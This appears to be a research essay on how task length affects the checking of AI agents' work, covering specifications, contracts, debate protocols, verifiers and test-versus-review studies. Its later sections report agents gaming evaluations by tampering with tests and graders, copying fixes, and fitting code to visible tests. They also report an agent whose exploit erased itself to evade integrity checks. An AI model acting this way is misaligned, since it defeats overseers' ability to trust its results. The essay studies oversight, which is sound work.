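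This supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but the billing company has only one program to check, and that may be easy. The theorem also doesn't imply that longer programs are harder to check. A program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about numbers and stop if it finds one, so deciding whether it halts means settling the conjecture. But a million-line program with no loops or other way to repeat an instruction certainly halts.

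More important, a customer can ask for work that is built to be checked. The company could insist that every loop in the new billing system has a fixed limit on its repetitions, so that the program is sure to halt. A comment on Wentworth's 2022 post gives an everyday example. Many websites don't let users write raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a given piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler formatting language that can't express most of the harmful things, though it also rules out some harmless pages.

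Agents can likewise supply proofs, tests or records with their work, but whether anyone receives this evidence depends on the people who build and run them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released code for 20 of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run for only nine. A computer can save seeds and traces during a run, so most of the missing evidence would have taken little effort to provide.

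Evidence of this kind covers only the properties that someone chose to check. A proof that every loop ends does not show that the program handles the two customers who pay quarterly correctly. So even without Rice's theorem, the pessimists still have the argument about intent, and it remains to ask how task length affects that argument.

### What length adds

Vague intentions cause trouble on short tasks too. The Qwen team built an AI judge to screen coding tasks drawn from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most of these tasks ask for a change to an existing program. Some of the instructions were a few words long and gave no usable context, or referred to private discussions that the agent could not read. Some tests required the program to reproduce a typo. Long tasks can have full specifications. The largest task in SpecBench is to write the core of an operating system, which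 takes about 110,000 lines of code in the reference version. Zhao and colleagues supply a specification meant to cover every requirement.

An equally thorough specification leaves more decisions open when the task is longer. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how people build and use agents, notes that real software work depends on implicit requirements, existing conventions and undocumented connections between modules. Suppose a one-day job involves 40 decisions and the specification settles 30 of them, leaving ten to the agent. The three-week billing job is 15 times as long, so it might involve 600 decisions. An equally thorough specification would settle 450 of them and leave 150 to the agent. To leave only ten, it would have to settle about 98% of them.

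Most open decisions, such as what to name files, do not matter to the company. But if one in ten does, the one-day job contains one guess that the company needs to know about, and the three-week job contains 15, mixed in with 135 that it can ignore. In this example the number of guesses per hour of work stays the same, so the argument supports the claim that *V* grows but does not show that *V*/*G* does.

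The company also has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding when tasks are longer. If people discover what they want by seeing results they dislike, they get 15 chances to do so with 15 one-day jobs but only one with a three-week job. The agent may also guess wrong on the first day of the long job, for example by rounding each line of an invoice before adding tax, and build two weeks of code on that guess before anyone sees it. The company can get more chances to correct the agent by asking it to stop and show its work every few days, but this requires more reviewing and turns one long task into several shorter ones.

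Opportunities for side effects also grow, but they depend more on what the agent can reach than on how long it works. An agent with access to the mailing list can send thousands of wrong invoices in ten minutes, while one that spends three weeks inside a sealed copy of the company's systems can damage nothing outside it until someone installs the result. For reasons like this, Wang and colleagues call a task "long-horizon" when its outcome depends substantially on the agent keeping track of earlier results, respecting the connections between them, or recovering from problems over repeated interactions, rather than when it exceeds some number of steps.

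Longer tasks leave a longer record to read. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 very long software and technical tasks and logged an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 1,360 hours, or 34 working weeks, to read one attempt. Totals like this usually count the same text again each time the model rereads its own history, so the real record is probably shorter. If only a twentieth of the tokens were new text, reading them would still take 68 hours.

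No reviewer would read the whole record at that pace, and many would not read any of it. A reviewer can instead search for particular commands, ask an AI model to pick out suspicious passages, or rely on tests of the finished program. The size of the record therefore matters most when she suspects a problem that neither the tests nor a search would reveal.

### Interactions between parts

Each of these quantities grows roughly in proportion to the work. If nothing else changed, longer tasks would take more hours to check, but checking time wouldn't grow relative to the time needed to do the task. Interactions between a task's parts can make that ratio grow too.

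Suppose a program has *n* components. Each can affect, or depend on, any of the other *n* − 1. Multiplying gives *n*(*n* − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Ten components form 45 pairs, 20 form 190 and 40 form 780. Each doubling of the components slightly more than quadruples the pairs.

A fault can also depend on three or more components. In one SpecBench task, the agent builds a database, and the tests it can see check four kinds of instruction separately: selecting data, joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A user may well want all four in a single query. Four features can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four triples and the full set), and ten features can combine in 1,013 ways. Zhao and colleagues argue that as programs get larger, the tests of single features grow much more slowly than the connections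 between components, the rules that several components must respect, and the paths that cross several features.

Suppose that each component would take a person two hours to build, and that a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each component and two minutes to check each pair. The one-day job has four components and six pairs, so checking it takes 1.2 hours, or 15% of the 8 hours a person would need to do the job. The billing system has 60 components and 1,770 pairs. Checking it takes 15 hours for the components and 59 for the pairs, a total of 74 hours, or 62% of the 120 hours a person would need. At these rates, checking a long enough job would take more time than a person would need to do it.

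The formula gives the largest possible number of pairs, and good engineers work hard to keep the number of connections well below it. In a modular design, components affect each other only through small, stated interfaces, and most pairs have no connection. If each component connects to at most *k* others, there are at most *kn*/2 connections, a limit that grows in proportion to *n*. With *k* equal to four, the billing system has at most 120 connections. Checking that many takes four hours, which brings the whole review to 19 hours and the share down to 16%, almost the same as for the one-day job.

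This works only if the interfaces include every connection between components. The part of the billing system that applies discounts and the part that calculates tax may never call each other, but if both change the same total in the database, the order in which they run affects the invoice. A reviewer who trusts the design diagram will not check that pair. She needs some assurance that there are no hidden connections, and the easiest way to get it is to use tools that enforce the separation, for instance by giving each component access only to its own data. Otherwise she has to look for hidden connections herself in all 1,770 pairs.

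Hidden connections also make failures harder to trace. A comment on Wentworth's 2024 post describes a hypothetical product that works only if all 100 workers who build it do their parts correctly. When it fails at launch, the worker who built one small connector cannot tell whether he was to blame, and finding out would be a large project in itself. A company can reject the product based on the failed launch alone, but it needs to check the parts if it wants to repair the product or know which of its agents to trust next time.

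How fast interactions grow therefore depends on the design, and length is only a rough guide. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their small tasks involve difficult interactions between features, while some of their large ones are modular and easier to split into parts.

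## The view that a task's structure matters more than its length

The billing system was a 120-hour job in both versions, but reviewing it took 74 hours when all 60 components could affect one another and 19 hours when each connected to at most four others. This suggests a third view, that a task's structure matters more than its length. If the parts of a long job meet at clear interfaces, a reviewer can check them one at a time. Without such interfaces, even a short job may be hard to check.

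Short programs in the language C often lack such interfaces. Li and Song (2026) explain in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* that whether a piece of memory is safe to use often depends on facts that one function establishes and several others pass along. A reviewer can read each function of a 100-line program separately, find nothing wrong, and still miss that one function uses memory another has already released.

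### A million steps, one at a time

At the other extreme, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle can be a very long task with perfectly clean parts. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to complete all of them without a mistake. In each call, the model was given the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned one move and the new position.

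For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

where *k* is the required lead. With one error per 1,000 answers, a run without voting would almost certainly fail within the first few thousand moves. With a lead of three, about one move in a billion goes wrong, so the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. But if each call has to produce *m* moves at once, the cost grows exponentially with *m*, because whole sequences of moves now have to match before they count as votes for the same answer.

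Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. When the researchers ran 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times, though one move in the full run needed 18 rounds. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they leave open how a system could find a good division by itself. The task also suits this method because the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs to know, while nobody has such a compact summary of a half-finished billing system.

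### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers write a contract for each part of a program. The contract states what the part may rely on (its assumption) and what it must deliver if that assumption holds (its guarantee). To check a part, a reviewer takes the assumption as given and asks whether the guarantee follows. She then checks that each part's guarantee supplies what the next part assumes.

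The billing company might produce its monthly invoices with a three-stage data pipeline:

| Stage | May assume | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Import | The shop's database lists every order | A table with a row for every order, giving the customer and the amount |
| Total | A table with a row for every order, giving the customer and the amount | The sum of each customer's rows |
| Invoice | A sum for each customer | One invoice per customer, for that sum |

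The reviewer checks the three stages and the two joins between them. If all five checks succeed, she can combine the stages' guarantees to conclude that, given a complete database, each customer gets one invoice for the sum of that customer's rows. A pipeline of *n* stages needs *n* checks of stages and *n* − 1 of joins. A 60-stage pipeline therefore needs 119 checks, though its stages form 1,770 possible pairs. If an engineer later rewrites one stage but keeps its contract, the reviewer only has to check that stage again.

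Suppose the import stage loses its connection halfway through, restarts, and copies some orders twice. The table still has a row for every order, so the stage meets its guarantee. The next stage adds up the rows correctly, and the last one prints the sums it receives. All five checks succeed even though some customers pay twice, because no contract requires the table to list each order only once.

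If the engineer who wrote the second stage had put "exactly one row per order" in its assumption, the check of the first join would have failed, because the import stage's contract doesn't guarantee that. An omission on one side of an interface is fairly easy to catch this way. When both sides omit the property, a reviewer who checks each stage against its contract will find nothing wrong. Finding the gap requires comparing the whole chain with what the company wants, for example by attempting a strict proof that customers pay what they owe, which would fail.

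Li and Song tested whether AI models can do this kind of checking with contracts in ordinary English, such as a note that a piece of memory "must not have been previously freed". Their system, NLForge, starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards, so each function's contract is ready before the model examines the functions that call it. This produced better results than giving a model the whole program at once on several groups of test programs, especially for smaller models. It did not help on other groups, and dividing the program sometimes caused new mistakes.

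Making contracts fit together seems to be the hard part. Li and Song cite a benchmark on which models that had verified 58% of single functions managed only 3.69% of tasks that combined several. Models also struggle to turn a person's wishes into formal conditions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept their meaning.

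Even so, contracts can make it possible to check programs too large to check whole. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents propose a contract for each function, and a conventional program tests the code against it. If the program reports a failure that could not happen in practice, the agents revise the contract. This system found bugs in real device drivers that the same kind of checking could not reach when applied to all the code at once.

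Contracts can cover an agent's actions as well as its code. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the contract lets an agent assume that a company's policy service provides valid authorisation data, and requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. A monitor can check every refund against that contract, however long the agent runs.

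### Finding one wrong step among a million

With contracts, the reviewer still has to check every part. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to leave her only a single disputed step to check. Two AI models argue about whether a piece of work is correct and narrow down their disagreement, and then a judge decides who is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could be used to check a large change to a program. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the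 one documented. The judge can settle that by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

A binary search can find the disputed step in a calculation. Say a model has added up a million orders and a critic disputes the total. Both accept that the running total started at zero, but they disagree about where it ended. The judge asks the model for its running total after 500,000 orders. If the critic accepts that figure, the dispute is about the second half of the orders; if not, the first half. Either way, 500,000 orders remain, with a running total that both sides accept at the start and dispute at the end.

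Each further question halves the number of orders again, so *n* questions reduce *T* steps to *T*/2^*n*. Getting down to one step takes log2 *T* questions, rounded up. For a million steps that is 20, since 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576. The judge then does one addition to see who is right. A calculation 15 times as long would need only four more questions.

The search is this quick because the running total contains everything the later additions need from the earlier ones. If the second half of a job instead needed an entire database from the first half, the debate between the two models would have to cover the whole database at every question.

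Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, extended this idea to work that depends on human judgement. They consider any yes-or-no question that a fixed procedure can settle in *T* steps, some of which may ask a person something, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. They proved that debate can settle the question with the following resources, up to constant factors:

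| Setting | Honest model's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always give the same answer | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A fixed number |
| The same, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | A fixed number |
| People's answers vary, with cross-examination | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

Here *S* is the amount of memory the procedure uses and *l* is the length of one question to a person. In cross-examination, each side can question a fresh copy of the other that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest model does little more work than the procedure itself, and the judge does far less. In the first two settings, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the third, the judge accepts a true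 claim at least three times in five and a false one at most twice in five, and repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable.

*K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to individual judgements. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *Kε*. If *K* stays the same as the procedure gets longer, the number of human judgements also stays the same. But *K* can be as large as *T*, the number of steps, and the reduction in human judgements disappears once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

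With cross-examination, one model writes out the result of every step and the other, the critic, names a step that it considers wrong, so they do not need a binary search. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge must read. For a calculation made of about a million elementary logic operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation the critic disputes and three more to check it. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge in any debate must read at least log2 *n* bits, so this method is close to the best possible.

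These theorems make strong assumptions. In the 2023 version, the models must be able to predict human judgements accurately and write out their full reasoning in a form that a careful person could in principle check from beginning to end. People's judgements must also be right, at least on average. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. The 2023 theorem allows the dishonest model to be far stronger, but it still requires the other model to be honest. If both models come from the same developer and share a blind spot, both may fail to raise an important point.

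### When nobody can find the faulty step

Binary search also requires a critic that can tell which half contains the mistake. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that this requirement often isn't met. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, yet neither can say which step is wrong, not even the one who wrote the argument.

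Their simplest example concerns a very large number, the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value *X* and none above it, so it is prime. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the two claims is false. But to say which one, the critic would have to learn something about where the factors lie, and finding factors is far harder than running the test. If the critic guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two and repeats the argument.

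A judge might learn to distrust that argument, because it replaces an easy question with a much harder one. The physics arguments looked more like honest ones. To build a physics argument of this kind, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process with further claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. At least one is then almost certainly false, and the debater can use it to defend the wrong answer without knowing which claim it is.

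To a judge, a sound argument and an obfuscated one can look almost the same. In both cases, one side says that the argument is probably fine and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. Nearly every step of the obfuscated argument is correct. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the argument is so robust that it fails only when 100 steps are wrong, the judge has an 88% chance of finding at least one with the same 20 checks. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find a flaw.

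Chen and colleagues worked out what random checks can achieve when there is only one model and no critic. They call a computation *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the human answers in it change. For such computations, one of their methods is secure against a cheating model with limited computing power, and it needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/*ε*, however long the computation is. No comparable method exists for all computations, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making less robust computations more robust through repetition, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

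Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring the first model to write out every step in a form that people can judge, so that the critic can examine each one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written-out argument can be far too long for an AI model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is quite short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a debate in which the critic does not need to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. A person judges the claim at the end of the chain. The prover gains points for errors in the estimates only if it gets their direction right.

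If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither model knows which, the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, the next error is about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument, and the estimator never has to find the flaw.

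The estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument, by making each probability slightly too low. If the argument depends on all its claims being true, small doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An honest prover can therefore be sure of a good score only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, for some modest number *ρ*.

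For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. That majority would disappear only if at least 100 of the 400 were wrong. If exactly 100 are wrong, chosen at random, each of the 400 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its claims to be true is much more fragile. If each claim is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong at once, the conclusion fails 20% of the time, so *ρ* is 20.

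If the prover splits its claims over *d* levels, the theorem guarantees that an honest prover with a stable argument scores at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, on nearly all questions it can answer. A prover that sometimes lies scores at most 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin, so training should favour true answers. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes *q* × 2^(3*q*) when each claim splits into *q* parts. With ten parts, that term is about ten billion, so each split must have only a few parts.

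The reward for honesty also shrinks with every level. Suppose a program has a million steps that must all be right, and it is split in half 20 times. Each split has a *ρ* of 2, because the claim fails if either half fails, so the guaranteed score is 1/2^21, about one in two million. A training signal that weak is no real improvement on checking steps at random. The method saves work only when *ρ* is well below the number of parts in each split, as when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion.

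Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only so that correct work can be accepted. The estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, but the debate also rejects true arguments that are too unstable. The first version of their paper had an error in its main theorem, and in July 2026 they published a correction that defines stability differently. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so it does not ensure the right verdict in any single debate.

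For software, they suggest the prover could supply many tests, so that doubts about any one test matter little. They also hope debate might handle the parts of a problem that rest on uncertain evidence, while a proof checker such as Lean handles the mathematical parts, where a single wrong step invalidates the proof.

### What it costs to check every step

The simplest alternative to finding the step that matters is to check every step. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested this on 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Their agent, based on the model MiniMax-M2.7, took about 46 steps per task and solved 75.5% of the tasks without step-by-step checks. In a preliminary experiment, the model proposed five actions at every step and picked the one it judged best. It solved 76.0%, at 2.32 times the cost.

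The gain is two or three more repairs out of 500, from a single run. Repeated runs without checks varied by about 1.4 percentage points, so the extra checks may not have helped. When the model checked only the closing phase of each repair, about 4% of steps, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Checking every fifth step gave only 75.0%, so the choice of steps to check seems to matter.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, SWE-VERIFIER, to decide when a check is worthwhile. It scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and SWE-VERIFIER picks the best. On average over repeated runs, this raised the share of solved repairs from 75.47% to 77.20%, with checks on 3.43% of steps and 1.09 times the original cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. When MiniMax-M2.7 instead checked its own actions at every step, it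 solved 75.27% at 3.35 times the original cost. The selective method also improved an agent based on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost.

More checking can make results worse. On a subset of 202 repairs, one version of SWE-VERIFIER scored 72.28% when it compared alternatives at fewer than one step in 200, but only 67.16% when it did so at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned to compare very different actions, while the agent's alternatives were often nearly identical. These experiments measure whether checks help an agent choose its next action, not how often a verifier would accept a bad repair.

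Structure also affects how much a verifier must read to make these checks. To judge an action in a software repair, the verifier may need to read everything the agent has done so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, checking all *T* steps means reading *T*(*T* + 1)/2 steps' worth of text, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the reading. The agent rereads its own history too, so the verifier's reading need not grow faster than the agent's. In the Towers of Hanoi, the verifier needs only the strategy, the last move and the current position for each check, so doubling the number of moves only doubles the reading.

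### Why checks concentrate on irreversible steps

When reviewers can't check every step, they usually concentrate on the irreversible ones. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that the step is wrong, and *D* the extra damage from discovering the mistake after the step instead of before it. If the check always catches the mistake, it is worth doing when *pD* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a check costs $5 and one step in 100 is wrong. If the step edits a file, a later test may catch a bad edit, and the agent can restore the old version. If that recovery costs $50, checking before the edit saves 50 cents on average, which doesn't justify the $5. If the step instead sends 3,000 invoices, and sending them wrong causes $20,000 in damage, the same check saves $200 on average.

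Reviewing only the irreversible actions weakens the link between checking time and task length. If an agent takes 2,000 actions to rewrite a billing system, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each needs 100 hours. If only 12 of the actions are irreversible, she can spend ten minutes on each of those and finish in two hours. A job twice as long with 12 irreversible actions would still take her two hours. Tests of the finished program would have to cover the remaining actions, and they will catch some mistakes and miss others.

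SWE-VERIFIER picks steps that look doubtful, whether or not anyone could undo them. This rule is sensible for repairs to a copy of a program, where almost every action is reversible. But when an agent can send payments or delete records, even a step that looks fine may be worth checking because a mistake would do so much damage.

The compromise requires someone to know in advance which steps are irreversible, which is not always obvious. The loosened permissions on the customer database are easy to restore, so a reviewer who checks only irreversible actions would let that change through. But if an intruder copies the data before anyone restores the permissions, the company cannot undo the leak.

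Checking single actions may also fail to make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues found that systems that monitor agents as they run offer guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. In a study they describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal.

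## How much of a long job does its final product show?

The optimists' case depends on long jobs ending in a product that a reviewer can judge without studying how the agent made it. Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on software. Only a few of these tests compared small jobs with large ones. The rest measured how reliable a particular check is, often on jobs that would take a person a few hours at most.

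### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic tests with human review of the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, or 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that cuts a passage out of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The maintainers had also written tests for the tasks (26 for the emoji function), which the model never saw.

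The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and asked whether the maintainers could add each one to the project without substantial further work. They judged that none was ready. They had looked for five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Submissions that passed the tests (4) | Submissions that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| The function does not do its main job | 25% | 100% |
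| Major parts have no adequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation is missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Code is wordy, fragile or hard to maintain | 50% | 64% |

The tests served their purpose fairly well, since three of the four submissions that passed did their main job. The other defects were about as common whether or not the code passed, so a pass gave a reviewer almost no information about them. But four submissions is a very small sample. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four ready, a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average task.

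A result of zero also makes the agent look further from success than it was, because any one defect was enough to fail. If an agent has a 50% chance of avoiding each of the five kinds of defect, and those chances are independent, it produces ready work 3% of the time. With a 90% chance of avoiding each kind, it does so 59% of the time. Both projects also have very high standards, and METR gave the model only a basic set of tools.

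METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison with more tasks and newer models. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five models released between 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

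That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the tests.

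Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written. The Decoder emphasises that many others failed to fix the problem or had other functional errors. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after reviewers comment on it. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. The most recent model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so agents in late 2026 may do better.

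The two studies show that bad work can pass tests on short tasks, but they don't show whether this gets worse on long ones. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average in the 2026 study and over 500 in the 2025 study. Reviewers would have accepted about half of the test-passing work in the 2026 study and none of it in the 2025 study. But the studies used different models, reviewers and standards. For example, METR's staff counted missing tests as a defect in 2025, while the maintainers ignored them in 2026. METR warns against comparing the results directly.

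The reviewers found all these defects by reading the product. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against relying on tests alone than against outcome checks in general. Larger changes do take longer to read. At 400 lines an hour, the rate used above for the gotree toolkit, a person reads a 17-line change in under three minutes and a 500-line change in an hour and a quarter.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could fail a correct fix. Some task descriptions also had several reasonable readings, only one of which would pass. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems to filter out such cases. The filtering seems to have worked, because METR's maintainers examined rejected changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected acceptable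 work. The filtering evidently did much less to keep bad work from passing.

### Shortcuts that leave no trace in the product

Even a reviewer who reads every line of the finished code will miss some things about how the agent produced it, because two very different runs can end in the same code. If one agent traces a bug to its source and fixes it, and another copies the project's own fix from the internet, their final files may be identical.

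The Qwen team measured how often this kind of thing happens in training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the score for a software repair comes from applying the agent's final change to the project and running the tests. The team had already removed some obvious opportunities to cheat. It deleted later changes from each project's recorded history, since these might contain the answer, and it cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. Then it ran an automated review of the trajectories of a model called Qwen-Turbo, covering the commands, the files it opened, its network access and its edits. The review looked for seven behaviours:

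| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the evaluation | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the change to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
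| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| All runs | | 60.0% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a below-average pass rate. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions made them less effective, though agents may also try such tricks when they are already stuck. Retrieving the solution was rare but effective, and the team could not prevent it just by cleaning up the environment, because it depends on where the agent looks.

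The team then added a process check to the training of another version of Qwen-Turbo. A monitor examined each full run for risky patterns, such as opening the original repair on GitHub, and runs that matched one received less reward. An AI reviewer periodically searched recent runs for new tricks, which the team added to the monitor's list.

On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed the tests with the help of a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% without the monitor to 0.56% with it, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Someone who saw only the test results would therefore have concluded that monitoring made the model worse, although the model solved about 50% more problems without shortcuts with the monitor.

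The real fall in hacked solutions may be smaller than the measured one. The monitor that shaped the training also classified runs as hacked or clean, so a shortcut it failed to detect would count as a clean solution.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on why someone is checking the work. It matters a great deal to a developer, because a model rewarded for copying answers gets better at finding answers to copy. A company that only wants a bug fixed may be happy with a copied repair, if the licence allows it. But some shortcuts leave the customer with a program that works only on the tests, or do damage elsewhere. An agent can also make the final state misleading. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* mentions an agent that designed an exploit to erase itself after running, so that file integrity checks would not detect it.

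The Qwen team's experiments show what outcome checks miss, but not how this changes with task length, because the team did not compare short tasks with long ones. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of the runs scored as successful on tasks of more than eight hours involved cheating. Without the same figure for shorter tasks, this does not show that cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer.

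### Larger programs

SpecBench gives the most direct evidence on the effect of program size, because it applies the same method to small and large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to the operating-system core described earlier. As in the database task, the tests visible to the agent check each feature separately. After the agent finishes, Zhao and colleagues run hidden tests that use the same features together, as a real user would.

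Zhao and colleagues measured the percentage of visible tests that an agent's program passes minus the percentage of hidden tests it passes. An agent that has built what the specification describes should do well on both, so the difference should be small. They found that the difference grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

The gap grows with the logarithm of the program's size, so doubling a program adds 28 × log10 2, or about 8.4 points. If the gap were 5 points for a program of 1,000 lines (an invented starting figure), it would be 33 for 10,000 lines and 61 for 100,000. The trend has to level off eventually, since the gap cannot exceed 100 points. On these numbers, a reviewer who sees the agent's program pass every visible test can be fairly confident about the small program but should assume that much of the largest one is broken.

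The gap that Zhao and colleagues treat as a measure of reward hacking would be the same whether an agent aimed only at the visible tests or honestly tried to make the features work together and failed. The visible tests overstate the program's quality either way, so the distinction hardly matters to a customer, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know what to fix. Code size is also only a rough substitute for hours of human work, and an operating system differs from a parser in more than length.

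SpecBench's hidden tests are outcome checks. They run the finished program without examining how the agent wrote it, and they still find the defects. The difficulty of checking a large program therefore comes more from the many additional combinations of features someone has to try than from faults that don't show in the product. This supports the claim that *V* grows, at least for anyone who has to think up those combinations. MirrorCode's designers largely avoided that work because they could get the right answers from an existing program.

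### Faults that appear when the work continues

Other defects remain harmless until someone builds on the program. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces 69 tasks in which an agent develops one program through 5 to 15 requests, starting each request from the code it left after the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each request, and the median limit for a whole task is 16 hours.

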